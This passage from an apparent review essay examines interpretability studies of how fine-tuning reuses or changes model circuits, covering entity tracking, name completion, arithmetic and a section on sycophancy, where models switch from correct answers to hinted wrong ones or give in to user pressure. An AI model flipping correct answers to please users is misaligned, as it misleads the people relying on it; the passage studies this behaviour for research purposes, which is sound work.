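The circuits in Llama and Goat match only roughly. Goat's circuit has 175 heads and includes 54 of the 72 in Llama's (75% recall), for a Jaccard overlap of 54/193, or 0.28. FLoat's circuit also has 175 heads and shares 54 with Llama's.

The growth from 72 to 175 heads may be partly an artefact of the search, because Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat, then removed those that contributed little. Llama also seems to use heads outside its 72. With the value fetchers disabled, the full model still had an accuracy of 0.19, while the circuit alone had an accuracy of zero. Some of the heads that look new in Goat may therefore have already contributed before fine-tuning. Circuits also don't always grow with fine-tuning. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied the same search and stopping rule before and after ordinary LoRA tuning, and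 the circuits became about half as large.

The appendix reports that Goat's circuit scores 0.77 when run with Llama's original weights, well above the full Llama model's 0.66. Silencing the heads outside that circuit therefore gives Llama 0.11 of the 0.16 improvement without any training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads work against the right answer. If so, arithmetic tuning may have helped partly by reducing interference with a mechanism that already worked. However, FLoat's equally large circuit reaches only 0.69 in Llama, so the size of this effect depends heavily on which heads the search selects.

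To find out which step had improved, they copied head outputs from the tuned models into Llama while both processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama to the tuned models' accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped substantially. For Goat, they copied the outputs of 56 value-fetcher heads.

This is weaker support for claim 2 than it looks, because the value fetchers come at the end of the circuit and their outputs also reflect every improvement in the earlier steps.

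Fine-tuning enhances the same mechanism at the level of the procedure. Patching has the same effects in all four models, so the tuned models still find the object's position and then fetch the object. The description is less accurate for the components, since more than half of Goat's gain depends on heads outside the original circuit. The evidence therefore supports claim 1 but only partly supports claim 2. There is also no sign of a wrapper, but fine-tuning doesn't need one when the base model already has a strongly relevant ability.

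### Completing a sentence with the right name

Goat's box tracking improved as a side effect of training on arithmetic. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) instead trained GPT-2 small, a real language model, directly on the task they examined. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that had appeared only once, here "Rebecca". Both the tuning and the test sentences were synthetic and came from 15 templates.

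Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for this task in 2022. Some attention heads detect that "Mark" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to reduce the name movers' attention to "Mark", and the name movers copy "Rebecca" into the prediction. Negative name movers lower the score of "Rebecca", while backup name movers take over if the main ones are disabled.

Chhabra and colleagues measured performance as the correct name's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) minus the repeated name's logit. In the original model, this lead was 3.55. They fine-tuned the model for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points. They also reported how much the new heads in each circuit added to the lead, so we can subtract this to get the lead from the original circuit alone and repeat the calculation for Goat.

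| Epochs | Lead, full model | Lead, original circuit alone | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 5.02 | 53% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 9.30 | 72% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 13.78 | 86% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.08 | 98% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.24 | 97% |

New heads matter early in fine-tuning, but after 25 epochs the original heads account for nearly all the gain. Chhabra and colleagues call this *amplification*. For example, the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and one backup head becomes a regular name mover. The negative name movers, which work against the right answer, also grow stronger.

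This clearly supports claim 1, but the test is easy. A lead of 3.55 already makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one (e^3.55 ≈ 35). Most of the later increase is therefore added confidence in answers the model already got right, and the easiest way to add confidence is to strengthen the heads that produce those answers. More natural tuning data had less effect. In versions of GPT-2 that others had tuned on instructions, mathematical text and Wikipedia articles, the lead was 5.39, 4.50 and 3.46, respectively.

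### Training the same circuit to be wrong

Chhabra and colleagues also tuned GPT-2 on three corrupted versions of the sentences:

- **A name from outside the sentence** ("Mark gave flowers to Stephanie"). After three epochs the right name still came out on top in their example, but only just, with a logit of 21.70 against 21.40 for an unrelated name. The name movers had lost their ability to copy the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced this to the inhibition heads, which now suppressed both names in the sentence.
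- **The repeated name** ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). After five epochs the lead had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "Mark", the negative name movers suppressed "Mark" instead of "Rebecca", and the inhibition heads had almost no effect.
- **A different giver** ("Tim gave flowers to Rebecca"). The circuit did not change noticeably, perhaps because the sentence still ended with a name that the old heads could copy.

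For the first two datasets, the name movers themselves changed in GPT-2. The wrapper account instead predicts that they would keep finding "Rebecca" and that a later component would replace the answer.

By contrast, the letter-counting models that Jain and colleagues trained to answer incorrectly still held the right count internally. The two results may be compatible, because GPT-2 could still represent which name is correct somewhere before the name movers. A probe could test this. The corrupted models do show that a mechanism can stay in the same place while its function reverses, a change that comparing circuits by overlap alone would miss.

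On claim 2, the damage was fairly localized and concentrated in the original circuit. When Chhabra and colleagues copied attention patterns from a corrupted model into the original one, the heads with the largest effects were mostly members of that circuit. The exceptions included a head in layer 8 that had become a new name mover for the repeated name.

Further training on correct sentences restored both the performance and the original mechanisms, which ended up stronger than in untouched GPT-2. The circuits found after this retraining were 95% and 96% faithful. The old mechanisms may have survived the corruption, but training on correct sentences also strengthens the same heads in a model that was never corrupted. Without a control that lacks the ability, we can't tell whether the model recovered the old mechanisms or relearned them.

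The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year. Training on correct examples strengthened the existing components. Training on examples with earlier years reversed the model's preference within three epochs. An important MLP layer switched from promoting later years to promoting earlier ones, then switched back after retraining.

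### Following the prompt instead of memory

Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily, but neither study of heads discussed so far included a circuit for an unrelated task. Gupta and Gupta (2026) included one in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, which examines what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. The model can follow the prompt or answer from memory, and some developers train models to follow the prompt more often.

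Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The test prompts contained artificial false claims. Among answers that gave either the prompt's claim or the memorized fact, the share that followed the prompt rose from 0.558 to 0.620 after supervised fine-tuning on conflicts between the two, and to 0.646 after DPO. On data like that used for DPO training, DPO raised the share from 0.586 to 0.964. GRPO made little difference.

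They then disabled each of the 336 heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most in each model. Seven or eight of the starting model's top eight were also in the top eight of every tuned model they checked. None of them were in the top eight for a task that only required recalling facts. Disabling the heads for resolving conflicts reversed the model's preference on 84% of conflict prompts but on fewer than 1% of recall prompts. The overlap is therefore specific to the task, which makes it stronger evidence for claim 1 than the overlap between Llama and Goat.

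A single direction in the activations strongly influences the same behaviour. Gupta and Gupta estimated this direction by taking the starting model's average activation when it followed the prompt and subtracting its average when it answered from memory. Adding the direction to the starting model's activations produced 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects.

Subtracting the direction from the tuned models suppressed their gains, but this second result is harder to interpret because the subtraction removed more than training had added. On the questions used for these tests, the starting model followed the prompt 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the DPO model and 27% for the supervised model after subtraction. The subtraction also made the models less likely to settle clearly on either answer. The result shows that the tuned models still depend on the direction, but not that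 their improvement consists of a stronger signal along it.

The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the "pre-existing" heads may have formed during pretraining or during that earlier tuning.

### Following a hint towards a wrong answer

Prakhar Gupta is also the first author of *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which does go back to pretrained models. The study looked at questions from standard multiple-choice benchmarks that a model answers correctly until the prompt contains a hint towards a wrong option. The four main types of hint, all generated from templates, were a suggested answer such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that showed the same question with a wrong answer.

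They call it a *flip* when the model switches from the right answer to the hinted one. To find the heads responsible, they replaced a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the hint, and counted how many flips this reversed. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the best eight heads together reversed 92%, 85% and 69% of held-out flips across the four types of hint. (In Llama, they had also used a fifth of these flips to select the heads.) Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The effect was less concentrated in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed 44%.

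Did instruction tuning create this circuit? Three months earlier, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that alignment tuning was mainly responsible for such biases, because base models usually gave in to hints much less than tuned models. The later study points to a problem with such comparisons. Researchers often test both models in chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, where many base models barely answer correctly. For questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly without the hint, the next table shows the share of answers that flipped with it.

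| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In chat format, tuning seems to make four of the six models more easily swayed by hints. In plain text, only OLMo-2 becomes more easily swayed, and the increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the models' written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Following hints is therefore an unwelcome ability that base models already have.

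That doesn't prove that they use the same heads. To test this, Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the base model's query and output weights for six important heads into the tuned model. These weights determine what a head looks for and what it writes to the residual stream. If tuning had built hint-following into them, the tuned model should then have resisted hints, but its behavior hardly changed. In Tulu-3-8B, a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts answered with the hinted option went from 80% to between 81% and 82%.

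This is good evidence that tuning didn't build the behaviour into those weights, but a copied head still receives its input from the tuned model's other layers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin did not patch individual heads in base models reading plain text, so the evidence for a shared circuit in that setting is indirect. Resetting one attention layer at a time to its output without the hint gives some further support, because the most effective layer to reset was the same before and after tuning in three of five models.

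### What 200 examples can switch on

If the heads already exist, a little training in chat format should be enough for the model to use them in that format. Gupta, Zhang and Jin fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. On questions where Llama's official tuned version had flipped, their model chose the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a version trained on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples of code raised the figure to between 81% and 91%.

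The eight heads found in the official tuned version accounted for much of this. Patching them reversed 54% to 73% of the flips after general tuning and 37% to 58% after tuning on code, while patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%. Fifty steps on unrelated material probably did not build a new circuit out of the same heads, so this may be the study's strongest evidence for claim 1. One weakness is that the models answered only about half of these questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the fully trained version.

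Some of the effect occurs without training. Placing eight general dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. The researchers also tested the same texts without marking who was speaking. Among questions the model could answer after either version, the marked turns caused flips on 46% and the unmarked text on none. The chat format appears to switch on an existing mechanism. This resembles the imitation jailbreak in the letter-counting model, where a different marker in the prompt brought back the old ability.

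A control experiment also bears on claim 3, that changes sit in later layers. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the first 12 of the tuned model's 32 layers into the base model, the rate of hinted answers in chat format rose from 21% to 90%, and accuracy without hints rose from 3% to 72%. The tuned model's figures were 80% and 74%. The early layers alone can therefore supply almost everything the base model needs to work in chat format, contrary to the idea that tuning adds a wrapper in the later layers.

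### What reinforcement learning strengthens

The Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model families have public checkpoints from before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin could compare each DPO checkpoint with the version trained from it. They measured how much a hint raises the probability of the hinted option. This effect was larger after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these increases remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The increases ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

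The exception was Tulu-3 at 70 billion parameters, where the effect changed by −0.1 points. We can infer little about larger models from this, because reinforcement learning had hardly altered this one. Its relative weight change was 45 times smaller than that of the 8-billion-parameter version.

To locate the change, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six of the 32 layers. These are middle layers, just before the heads that attend most to the hinted letter, which they call *readers*. For hints of the form "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. This shows that the difference takes effect in a fairly localized part of the model, but the changed weights may be in earlier layers, because attention patterns depend on everything those layers have computed.

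The researchers fixed pass-or-fail rules for many of their tests in advance, although only their own log records the dates. They list 13 rules that the results did not meet. Seven of these bear most directly on the circuit:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing only the readers' attention to the hint moves at least 60% of the difference | 36% to 37% in OLMo-2, nothing in Tulu-3 |
| Changing attention to the hint throughout the model moves at least 60% in all four comparisons | 51% in one Tulu-3 comparison |
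| Swapping the six middle layers has more than twice the effect of any control set of layers | Failed in Tulu-3, where some random sets moved 63% to 74% |
| For new types of hint, each control set moves less than 30% | One Tulu-3 control moved 47% |
| The readers attend more to the hinted letter after reinforcement learning, with t above 2 | t = 1.1 in Tulu-3 on one set of questions |
| In base models, more attention to the hint in the middle layers always increases its effect, and does so more than in other layers | In OLMo-2 the effect fell slightly at the last step |
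| Patching the heads reverses at least half of the cases where a model retracts a right answer after a challenge | 44% in Llama |

The other six were about finer details of the attention calculation, a ceiling effect with very strong hints, and side questions such as whether reasoning before answering protects a model.

Several of these are near misses, but the failures involving the readers and the control layers matter for claim 2. The random sets that did well in Tulu-3 included layer 17, which contains an important head from the circuit. In a second round of controls that left this layer out, every random set stayed below 30%. Layer 17 is therefore a reasonable explanation for the earlier result, though the researchers found it on the same questions that had produced the failure. The change acts through a region of the network and can't be attributed to the few heads that read the hint.

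In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, which fits the pattern of fine-tuning producing a stronger effect through old components.

### Hints outside multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are convenient because the answer is a single letter, but they may exaggerate the circuit's importance. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested the same heads on open questions in which the user states a wrong belief. In Gemma-2-2B, patching them reversed 15.6% of flips, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. Patching the heads that pass on the hint's effect, without the readers, reversed 10 of the 56. The circuit therefore plays at most a modest role when the model writes out an answer.

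In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results. They searched the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B for the attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion, first on multiple-choice questions and then on open questions. Eight of the top ten heads were the same in both searches, and the heads' effects in the two settings had a correlation of 0.85.

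Chen, Ying and colleagues ranked individual heads by their effect on the scores of the right and wrong answers and compared the rankings between formats, whereas Gupta, Zhang and Jin counted how often a fixed set of heads changed the final answer. The same heads can rank highest in both formats and still be too weak to reverse most answers in one of them. The two groups also selected their heads differently, with Chen, Ying and colleagues concentrating on the layers before the model retrieves an answer.

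Even within conversation, the mechanism for giving in to users depends on the kind of pressure they apply. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the original answer when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative. A test of whether fine-tuning preserved a mechanism for giving in would therefore have to specify the kind of pressure, much as Jain and colleagues tied each ability to a range of inputs.

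## Tasks the base model performs badly: arithmetic and other new skills

Before fine-tuning, Llama could already follow most of the boxes and GPT-2 completed about 98% of the name sentences correctly, so each had a working mechanism that fine-tuning could improve. Wang and colleagues object that such tasks favour reusing an existing mechanism. Some of the earlier studies also tuned on general data instead of the task they examined. Developers more often fine-tune a model on something it does badly, and it may then have no good mechanism to keep.

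Claim 5 predicts that reuse will weaken on tasks the base model performs badly. A large gain on such a task is also a harder test of claim 2, because changing a few components may not be enough to produce it.

### Five kinds of arithmetic

Wang and colleagues generated five sets of synthetic problems by rule. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, which was pretrained on natural text, on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest.

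| Task | Example | Before tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 161 + 93 = | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(189, 84) = 756, LCM(200, 400) = | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201; for x = 1, 2, 3, 4, y = 206, 211, 216, | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

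The gains are large, but Pythia had partly learned these skills before tuning. It already got 46.9% of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, while random guessing among a few hundred numbers would be right less than 1% of the time. Two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 are closer to a new skill. Pythia solves 0.9% of them before tuning and up to 64.7% after ordinary LoRA.

### Why edges change more than nodes

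Wang and colleagues extracted circuits before tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. They used EAP-IG, a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which gives each connection a score:

```
score = | (corrupted activation − clean activation) · average gradient |
```

The gradient measures how strongly a small change affects the output, and it is averaged over five steps between the clean and corrupted activations. The circuit is the 5% of connections with the highest scores.

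Fine-tuning changed the circuit's edges (the connections between components) two to three times as much as its nodes (the components themselves) on addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. Edges also changed more under full fine-tuning, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

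The ratio is weak evidence for this, because a component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its selected connections. Makou and colleagues count 80,581 connections between about 400 components in Pythia-1.4B. Selecting 5% of these gives about 4,000 connections, and each has two ends, so an average component has about 20. If 30% of the selected connections changed at random, almost every well-connected component would remain in the circuit. So we would expect connections to change more than components whatever fine-tuning did.

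Repeated extractions from the same model can also produce different edges, as Makou and colleagues found. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with EAP-IG. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes this instability partly to the cut-off, because a small fluctuation in an edge's score can decide whether it is included. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a useful comparison from a different task, in which an irrelevant number influences a model's estimate. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their top edges, while circuits for low and high numbers within one model shared 66% to 71%, so instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than changing the prompt did.

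EAP-IG may also be unreliable on these particular models. Makou and colleagues found that, on their copying task, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of Pythia models above 160 million parameters. A slower method, which removes connections one by one, produced circuits of the same size that recovered 79% to 99%.

However, noise probably does not explain all the changes. Their number fell steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy rose, whereas noise of a constant size would have kept producing them at the same rate. Wang and colleagues also gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most. With the smaller of two LoRA settings, this beat giving it to five random layers on all five tasks in the table, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The chosen layers had a higher learning rate on several tasks, and the published settings do not list the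 rate for the random layers, so part of the gain may come from the learning rate rather than the choice of layers.

On claim 2, the changes affect many more than a handful of components. In the addition circuits, most of the changed edges are in the middle layers, and most of the new nodes are in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly change, which is consistent with part of claim 3.

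*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also reports new components. After supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's answers), the circuits of a small mathematics model contained many attention heads that the starting model's circuits lacked. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added far fewer.

### What a faithful circuit means when the answers are wrong

On sums up to 300, the untuned Pythia is wrong 82% of the time, so even a faithful circuit mostly accounts for its errors.

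The corrupted prompts further limit what can be concluded. For addition and subtraction, the corruption changes the operation, so 12 + 7 becomes 12 − 7. Connections that carry information about the operation therefore score highly. A model that can't add could still use them to give larger numbers after a plus sign than after a minus sign.

The comparison before and after tuning may therefore be between a circuit for guessing and a circuit for calculating. If so, new edges would show that Pythia learned to calculate, not that it stopped using an earlier method of calculation.

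Removing the circuit does not solve the problem, because accuracy that is already zero cannot fall. When Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining, they could not calculate necessity at checkpoints where accuracy was zero. The model's accuracy on addition rose from 2% to 37% only in the final stage, which probably contained more data resembling the test tasks.

Pythia allows a better test because, at 18.3% accuracy, it answers about 180 of the 1,000 held-out problems correctly. We could extract one circuit from these problems and another from the ones it gets wrong, then run both in the tuned model. If the circuit from the correct answers solved far more problems in the tuned model, fine-tuning would have extended a mechanism that previously worked only some of the time.

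### Old number features in a new calculation

A model without a working mechanism for addition can still have useful parts for one. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* by fine-tuning GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on template questions about sums of two numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.7% accuracy.

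The tuned model represents numbers partly as waves that repeat at fixed intervals. For 15 + 93, it combines several pieces of information:

1. Slow waves favour numbers in the neighbourhood of 108.
2. A wave with period 2 favours even numbers.
3. A wave with period 10 favours numbers that end in 8.

Only 108 fits all three. The MLPs mainly estimate the answer roughly, and the attention layers mainly find its last digit. When Zhou and colleagues filtered the slow waves out of the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 35.9%. When they filtered the fast waves out of the attention outputs, it fell to 78.4%. Filtering the fast waves out of the MLP outputs or the slow waves out of the attention outputs did little harm.

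The same waves appear in the number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens before the first block, and they come from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL trained on addition from random weights had no fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. Pretraining made a larger difference in GPT-2 small, which reached only 54.0% from random weights. With frozen pretrained embeddings and all other weights starting out random, it reached 100% in all five runs.

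This experiment includes a control that never had the old ability, which most studies of real models lack. It shows that pretrained number features are enough to make a new addition mechanism much easier to learn. It also separates the reuse of features from the reuse of circuits, since the GPT-2 small that succeeded had kept its old features but none of its old circuits.

In larger models, some of the calculation may also exist before tuning. GPT-J and Phi-2 cannot do these sums without examples, but their layers show waves with similar periods when the prompt includes four examples, even with no change to their weights.

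### Following components through fine-tuning

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues tracked the circuits of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, both pretrained on natural text, through ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning. The target tasks ranged from natural film reviews to synthetic arithmetic. The researchers usually trained the models on science questions at the same time to preserve their general abilities.

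Chen and colleagues conclude that attention components shift much more than MLPs. They associate attention with skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLPs with stored facts. On two skill tasks, the circuit distance in Mistral was about 1.6 for attention and 0.8 for MLPs. On two factual tasks, it was about 1.2 and 0.4. (All distances here are in units of 10⁻⁵.)

They then compared tasks on which Mistral's accuracy was already above 70% with tasks on which it was below 40%. They also tuned Mistral on 500 questions from each of the easier tasks, using only questions it had already answered correctly. Each row of the table averages three tasks.

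| Before tuning | Change in accuracy (points) | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | +3 to +23 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 100% on selected questions | −7 to −3 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Below 40% | +30 to +39 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Attention changed about 1.7 times as much on the difficult tasks as on the easy ones, which is the direction claim 5 predicts. But the circuits for mastered tasks also changed considerably, even when Mistral's performance had no room to improve.

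The averages hide an exception to the main pattern. On choosing between "he" and "she", the MLPs moved further than attention did.

Attention on the difficult tasks has the largest distance but also the lowest stability, so sampling error may account for part of its movement.

The questions that Mistral had already answered correctly are also an odd test of mastery, because accuracy on them could only fall. It did fall, so some of the movement may reflect damage or overtraining on 500 examples rather than a harmless relocation of a working mechanism.

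### Why the entity-tracking result looks different

These results seem to contradict the finding that Llama's box-tracking circuit still works in Goat. The studies differ in their tasks, fine-tuning data and measures, and we can partly separate the effects of these differences.

| Study | Task and starting point | Tuned on the same task? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Boxes, 66% right | No | Old circuit run in the tuned model | Old heads still work but carry less than half of the gain |
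| Chhabra and colleagues | Names, nearly always right | Yes | Contribution of new heads | Old heads carry 97% of the gain |
| Wang and colleagues | Arithmetic, 10% to 47% right | Yes | Edges and nodes that enter or leave | Many edges change |
| Chen and colleagues | Various, from below 40% to 100% right | Yes | Circuit distance | Attention moves, even on mastered tasks |

The task explains part of the difference, since movement is greater where the model starts badly. It cannot explain why mastered tasks move too.

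Tuning directly on the task is not a sufficient explanation either, because Chhabra and colleagues did so and still found that the old heads accounted for nearly all of the performance. The mix of training tasks matters more than the amount of data. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of name-completion examples from 500 to 100,000, the attention distance changed only from 1.57 to 1.50. For a pattern-copying task, the distance was 1.43 when Mistral trained on that task alone and 1.85 when it trained on ten others as well.

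The measure seems to matter most. Circuit distance treats a stronger mechanism and a relocated one alike:

| Change | Head A's effect | Head B's effect | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A grows stronger | 0.2 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 |
| The work moves from A to B | 0.2 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both groups tuned on name completion. Chhabra and colleagues saw the same heads grow much stronger in GPT-2 and called it amplification. Chen and colleagues found a distance of about 1.5 in Mistral, nearly as large as for arithmetic, and called it migration. The two descriptions are compatible, but the models differ, so we can't be sure the same thing happened in both.

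The box-tracking result also conflicts less with the arithmetic results than it seems to. Llama's and Goat's box-tracking circuits have a node overlap of only 0.28, so an overlap measure would have suggested that fine-tuning had created a new circuit. Running the old arithmetic circuits in the tuned Pythia and Mistral models, as Prakash and colleagues did for box tracking, would settle whether those models still use them.

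### Forecasting which components will matter

If circuits move during tuning, a map of the base model is a poor guide to which parameters to train. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to forecast the later map instead. All three also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly, using 1% of the training data for one epoch at 1% of the normal learning rate.
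2. Record how the weights changed. This gives the direction in which training starts to move them.
3. Score every component in the base model by approximating the effect of patching its activation.
4. Estimate how fast each score changes as the weights move in that direction, both at the start and at a point K times as far away as the trial run went.
5. Use the average of the two rates to project the score forward. Repeat this for ten values of K, average the results and rank the components.

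In plain terms, the projection is:

```
future score ≈ current score + K × (rate at start + rate at end) / 2
```

Suppose a component has a score of 0.10, which rises by 0.02 per trial-sized step at the start and by 0.01 at the projected end. With K = 20, its future score is 0.10 + 20 × 0.015 = 0.40. After tuning, it would matter more than a component with a steady score of 0.30, though it matters less now.

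The formula assumes that training continues in a straight line in the direction of the trial run, and that the rate changes smoothly enough for the average of its values at two points to represent the whole path. Real training can change direction, particularly when a model learns a skill in stages.

We can get the same quantity more simply. If the path is straight, the weights at its end are the base weights plus K times the trial change, so we can score the components directly in a model extrapolated to those weights. The formula only approximates those scores. Chen, Zhu and Wang compare their forecast with scores from the trial model, but comparing it with scores from the extrapolated model would show whether the extra mathematics helps.

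Choosing K is also difficult. To find a good range for each task, the researchers compared forecasts with the circuit of a fully tuned model, which is what they wanted to predict. The best values were between 10 and 80 for tasks with almost no initial accuracy and below 10 for tasks the model partly knew. Later users could apply these ranges without tuning the model first. The researchers also trained a probe to predict K, but its training labels came from fully tuned models too.

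### Prediction or useful selection?

Chen, Zhu and Wang used the forecast to decide where to concentrate training in Mistral-7B. In one version, they trained only the top 20% of individual weights. In the other, they used LoRA and gave important components more trainable parameters.

| Basis for the choice | Boolean logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA | Arithmetic, 20% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 99.7% | 71.8% | 15.7% (all weights) |
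| Random | 99.6% | 76.4% | 43.8% |
| Scores in the base model | 99.8% | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Scores after the trial run | 99.96% | 99.6% | 87.2% |
| Forecast | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

The forecast gives the best results, especially when training is limited to individual weights. However, the arithmetic is easier than it sounds, because a rough estimate is enough. Each question has seven options, and many of the wrong ones are far from the answer or are not numbers. For 80 + 29, the options include 109, 378, 54942 and a string of random letters. Guessing would score 14%, so training all the weights left Mistral close to chance.

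Chen, Zhu and Wang also tested Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-30B on arithmetic with five or six operations. The forecast again gave the highest accuracy of the methods compared. This test measured only accuracy and computing time, so the evidence about circuits comes from Mistral.

That evidence is much weaker than the accuracies suggest. On four tasks, 28% to 36% of the forecast's top 50 items (components or individual neurons) were also in the fully tuned model's top 50. For scores from the base model, the overlap was 18% to 26%. The forecast is therefore better than the base model's scores, but it still misses about two thirds of the list. Two fully tuned models with different random seeds might not agree perfectly either, and their overlap would show how much overlap to expect from a good forecast.

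Using scores from after the trial run raised LoRA accuracy on arithmetic from 83.5% to 99.6%. On the four circuit tasks, however, these scores' overlap with the fully tuned model was only 18% to 22%, no better than the base model's. Scores can apparently guide training well without predicting the final circuit well, although the accuracy and overlap results come from different tasks.

Even the highest-ranked components had current scores at least ten times smaller than their projected changes, so the forecast ranking depends almost entirely on the direction of the first training steps. For now, the method is better described as a way to pick useful parameters to train than as a prediction of mechanisms.

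### Does relevance predict where reuse fails?

The testbed's condition correctly predicts the broad direction of these results. Circuits change more during fine-tuning on tasks that the model does badly, just as the letter-counting models kept their old ability less well when it did not help with the new task. None of these studies varied the learning rate to see whether the old mechanism survived, so that half of claim 5 remains open.

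Initial accuracy is a poor measure of relevance, though. GPT-2's number features are not relevant in the testbed's narrow sense, since no simple transformation turns them into a sum and the model still has to learn a calculation over many layers. Yet they raise GPT-2 small's accuracy after training from 54% to 100%. The testbed's categories cover only complete abilities, not parts that a model can combine in new ways. A real model has many such parts, so fine-tuning can reuse its features even when it can't reuse its circuits.

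Conversely, high accuracy after tuning does not show that the model learned the intended skill. Wang and colleagues' linear functions may allow a shortcut similar to counting a's and adding one. In their printed example, x rises by one each time, so the model can continue the sequence of y values without using the formula.

| Values of x | Right final value of y = 5x + 201 | Continue the sequence |
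|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 221 | 221 (right) |
| 1, 2, 3, 7 | 236 | 221 (wrong) |

If all the tuning problems follow the example, continuing sequences is a weakly relevant ability, and the tuned Pythia could score 98.6% without evaluating any functions. Testing it on values of x that skip a number would show whether a real model takes the same kind of shortcut as in the testbed.

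## Whether abilities that seem lost return quickly in real models

Training a model on new tasks often lowers its accuracy on old ones. According to Claim 4, reverse fine-tuning will quickly undo this loss. Real language models do often regain lost abilities quickly. But Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so we cannot tell from the number of steps whether training hid the ability or removed it.

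### What a fast return can mean

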